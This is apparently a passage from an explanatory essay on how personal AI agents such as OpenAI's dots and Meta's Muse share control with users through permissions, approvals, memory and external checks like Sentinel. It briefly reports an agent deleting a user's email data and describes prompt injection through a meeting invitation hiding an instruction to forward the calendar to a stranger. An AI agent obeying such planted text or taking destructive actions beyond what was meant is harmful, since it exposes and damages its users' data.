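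How much this matters depends on the preference. If a note affects two meetings a week and the model follows it 98% of the time, the model will go against it about twice a year. That is fine if the note is about a favorite room, but not if it protects the time when the user collects a child from nursery. For a hard constraint like that, a check in the calendar software that rejects any meeting at that hour would be more reliable than a note, because it doesn't depend on the model.

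## How do personal agents share control with users today?

The personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2026 usually read and prepare things without asking, but ask before they send a message or spend money. Users can widen or narrow these permissions in advance. The rules depend mainly on the kind of action, not on how sure the agent is that the user would want it. This makes the rules easy to understand, but an agent with full permission to move a meeting can still choose a time its user dislikes.

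KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Dots Reach Plus and the UK* notes that OpenAI's privacy pages are the company's description of its own product, not an independent audit. The same caution applies to other companies' accounts of their agents. They explain how the controls should work, but users need to know more than that.

### OpenAI's dots

A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations, with its own computer and browser on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI's launch post of 29 September, *Introducing dots*, calls dots "always-on agents". At first only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use them. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people use them. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month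 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using a dot to spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts.

When the user isn't working with it, a dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help. It has only read access while it does this, so it can't send an email or change an appointment. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

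Some actions always need the user's involvement. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, explains that a dot should ask before making a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over. If the user approves, a dot can also sign in to a website with a saved password, and it stays signed in until the session expires. Someone who lets a dot into a clinic's website to check one appointment may therefore be letting it return later without asking again. Clearing that site's cookies signs the dot out.

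Users can choose which apps to connect and whether the dot must ask before it opens each new website. They can also write standing instructions, for example that the dot may draft emails but must ask before sending them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act, which matters because a language model doesn't always follow its instructions.

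Memory is harder to control. A dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user and then learns how the user likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Users can't yet view, change or delete a dot's memories individually, as they can with ChatGPT's. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has. Deleting the dot also deletes its memory.

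An outdated preference could therefore be difficult to remove. Suppose a dot has fifty memories, including an outdated one that its user avoids afternoon meetings. The user can tell the dot that afternoons are fine again, but can't check that the old memory is gone. Deleting the dot should remove that memory, but also the other 49, which may still be useful. The preference could even come back, because a new dot starts from ChatGPT's memory, which may also include it.

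The user can pause a dot at any time and see what it has done in an activity view. Pausing prevents further actions but doesn't recall an email already sent. Withdrawing access can take several steps. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect the account. The user has to disconnect it separately, and may also be able to unlink it through the calendar provider.

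### Muse, Cowork and Gemini Agent

Meta uses a separate system called Sentinel to control its agent Muse's access to the internet and connected services, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Because the two are separate, faulty reasoning in Muse doesn't automatically lead to a harmful action. But Sentinel would probably let Muse put a meeting at a terrible time if Muse had permission to change the calendar.

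Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but can do some low-risk tasks without approval. Users can let it read from a service without letting it change anything there. They can also limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. For example, a user might let Muse rearrange meetings during a week of building work. The permission would then expire automatically, which is useful because people often forget to withdraw permissions they no longer need.

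Muse also remembers things about people other than its user. Fast Company Middle East repeats Meta's example of a dinner party, where Muse can recall guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. This is helpful, but the guests may not know the agent has this information, and the host controls the permission settings.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can send email, manage a calendar and run tasks on a schedule. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* explains that the agent pauses when it needs approval or more information. Pausing is safe if nothing is urgent. But if Cowork needs approval to postpone a ten o'clock meeting and the user is on a plane until noon, it will wait too long, as the first version of Electric Elves did.

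Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* suggests asking the experimental agent to rebuild a calendar around the user's goals, with the user supervising. This requires many more guesses about preferences than moving one meeting does. If the agent makes twelve changes and each has a 95% chance of suiting the user, the chance that all twelve do is only 54%, assuming the errors are unrelated. The user therefore has to check each change as well as whether the new week seems reasonable overall.

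### Moving a meeting to fit a medical appointment

OpenAI documents ChatGPT's permission steps in enough detail to trace a request through them. Suppose a clinic emails Ruth to offer her an appointment at two on Thursday, but she has a project meeting with four colleagues at half past two. She has connected her Apple email and calendar to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT can read both and update events. She types, "Make room for my clinic appointment on Thursday."

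What happens next depends on which permission she has chosen.

| Ruth's setting | Reading her email and calendar | Sending a changed invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Goes ahead | May ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

OpenAI doesn't offer the last setting as a general default, though it may be available for a particular app or account. OpenAI includes sending an invitation and editing a record among its examples of actions that may need extra review. Moving Ruth's meeting involves both, since calendar programs usually notify everyone invited.

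Suppose that Ruth has chosen "allow read actions" and that ChatGPT decides to move the project meeting to Friday at ten.

| Step | Who decides | Who feels the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the clinic's email and the calendar | Ruth, through her standing permission | Ruth |
| Move the meeting, not the appointment | Ruth, in her request | Nobody yet |
| Allow 45 minutes for travel | ChatGPT, by inference | Nobody yet |
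| Choose Friday at ten | ChatGPT, by inference | Nobody yet |
| Change the event and notify the others | Ruth, when she approves | Ruth and four colleagues |

ChatGPT has to stop and ask Ruth only at the last step, after it has already inferred how she would like to rearrange her week. It shows her a card describing the app and the proposed action. Depending on the action and her account, she may be able to refuse, allow it once, or allow this kind of action in future. She can still object to Friday if she reads the card carefully, but if she sees it as a request for permission to use her calendar, she may approve a time she would never have picked.

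A refusal on the card wouldn't show whether Ruth dislikes Friday at ten or wants to speak to a colleague first. She can explain in the chat, but it might be easier if ChatGPT let her choose from two or three meeting times, as PTIME did, before asking to send anything.

If the card offers "always allow", one tap can give permission for other actions as well as this meeting. OpenAI doesn't offer that choice for actions that need additional safety review, or as a lasting permission in employer-run workspaces. These limits are sensible because Ruth is probably thinking only about Thursday's meeting when she taps the card.

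The message to Ruth's colleagues only needs to say "I have a conflict on Thursday." Because ChatGPT has access to the medical reason for the change, it could easily mention the clinic in a polite explanation. OpenAI lists sharing health information among the actions that may need review, but Ruth still has to read the message to catch the disclosure.

Ruth can move the meeting back to Thursday, but that won't completely undo the change. Her colleagues will get a second notice, and one of them may already have moved another meeting to be free on Friday.

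A dot might have found the clash before Ruth mentioned it, because it can read email and calendars during its background research. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that OpenAI says dots can schedule meetings. OpenAI's description of the four permission levels covers ChatGPT's connected apps generally and doesn't mention dots, so a dot may not follow exactly the same steps.

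### Should permission depend on confidence?

Horvitz's rule weighed how likely the user was to want an action against the harm if the program was wrong. Permissions based on the type of action roughly account for the harm, but not for how likely the user is to want the action.

Suppose an agent could send an email confirming a dentist's appointment that its user has just agreed to. It estimates a 99% chance that this is right, and a mistake would do 5 units of harm. It could also shorten a private two-hour block in the calendar to one hour, because the user seldom seems to need the second hour. It estimates only a 60% chance that this is right, and a mistake would do 1 unit of harm. The expected harm of acting without asking is 0.05 for the email and 0.4 for the calendar block. If interrupting the user with a question does 0.2 units of harm, the agent should send the email and ask about the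 block. A rule based on types of action could easily do the reverse, because only the email affects someone else.

I still think it's reasonable for companies to start with rules based on the type of action. An agent that estimates it is 99% likely to be right may be right only 90% of the time. Sending the email then has an expected loss of 0.5, so the agent should have asked. A rule that it must always ask before sending doesn't depend on that estimate. Users can also predict what an agent will do under such a rule, and Shneiderman considered that predictability essential.

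An agent could combine the two approaches by asking for approval whenever the type of action requires it, and asking about the user's preference whenever it is unsure what they want ("Do you still need the whole two hours?"). The question about preference might save the user from finding and reversing a change that the permission settings had allowed.

### Do people read what they approve?

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex, which can make the agent less safe. They gave this as a reason for letting Muse carry on with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

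Their argument depends on how quickly people stop paying attention. Suppose an agent proposes 40 actions a week. Five are sensitive, each with a 4% chance of being a mistake that does 50 units of harm. The other 35 are routine, each with a 2% chance of being a mistake that does 1 unit of harm. If the user checks nothing, the expected weekly harm is 10 units from the sensitive actions and 0.7 from the routine ones. Assume that users catch every mistake in the requests they read and none in the others.

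| | Share of requests read | Expected cost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 40 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Ask about the 5 sensitive actions | 90% | 1.7 |

With these numbers, asking less is much safer. But leaving aside the time it takes, asking about everything is safer if the user would still read more than about 84% of the requests. Axios reports the executives' concern without figures, so it doesn't show whether Muse's users would read that many.

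A company can't settle this from its approval records either. A 98% approval rate could mean that 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong and users catch them all. It could also mean that 10% are wrong but users read only a fifth of the requests and approve the rest without looking, in which case they approve eight wrong actions in every hundred proposals.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to know which proposals were wrong. They could add a few deliberate mistakes, such as a meeting at three in the morning, and keep them from taking effect even if the user approved them. If users caught nine out of ten in the first week and five out of ten in the eighth, that would be good evidence that approval had become a habit. Some of the mistakes would have to be subtle, since a user who notices a meeting at three in the morning may still miss one that overlaps with the school run.

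### When something goes wrong

Meta announced Muse after reports of other agents deleting people's data. Axios mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee, who wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people can run on their own computers.

Axios doesn't give the cause, and the remedy depends on what it was. If the agent misunderstood what she wanted to keep, an approval request listing the items would have given her a chance to stop it. If it lost track of an instruction to ask first, another written instruction might not have helped, and she needed a check outside the language model. If she had approved a vague request to tidy up, the approval itself was the weak point. The case shows that giving an agent access to email can go badly wrong even for someone who works at an AI company, though one case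 can't show how often agents do this.

Agents can also follow the wrong person's instructions. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page for an agent to obey. A meeting invitation might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's calendar to a stranger. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its defences reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Read-only background research is a useful protection because a dot that can only read can't forward anything. When a task involves sending email, the user may have to notice that the recipient is wrong.

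Even when an agent does exactly what the user approved, the user can't control all the consequences. According to Axios, the restaurant booking service Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Someone who asks an agent to move a dinner reservation because of a late meeting could therefore lose their Resy account, even if the agent books the new table.

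### The case for wider autonomy

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Engadget that users who want Muse to be as helpful as possible have to become more comfortable giving it access to more and telling it what matters to them. An agent can't resolve a clash between two calendars if it can see only one of them. But an agent can have permission to see information without permission to change it, as in OpenAI's read-only background research. A user who wants better suggestions may not need to give an agent more power to act.

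The better argument for letting agents act without approval is that waiting for it can mean missing an opportunity. Suppose Ruth is in the clinic with her phone off when a colleague replies that Friday is impossible but Monday at nine would work. By the time she sees the agent's request for approval two hours later, the colleague may have given that slot to someone else.

She could avoid this by setting a range in advance. For example, she might let the agent move this one meeting to any time between nine and four on Friday or Monday, with permission that expires Thursday night. She would still decide which times are acceptable, and the agent could handle the replies. Muse's permissions for a particular task and period seem well suited to this, although Axios doesn't describe anything as specific as a range of times.

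It is harder to tell whether users want this much autonomy. Ortiz describes the launch of dots as generally well received, but someone can like a dot and still want to approve every email. Having a dot also does not mean that someone asked for one, because OpenAI turns them on by default for Enterprise customers. The settings people still use after several months would be better evidence, particularly if OpenAI also reported how many people had changed them deliberately.

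KBY Technologies advises new users to connect one app with read access, keep approvals on for anything that sends or spends, and check the activity view after a week before allowing more. This is a cautious start, but a week is too short to reveal uncommon mistakes, as was the two-week trial of Electric Elves. A dot that takes 20 actions a week and gets one in every 200 wrong would make about five mistakes a year, but would have a 90% chance of making none in the first week.
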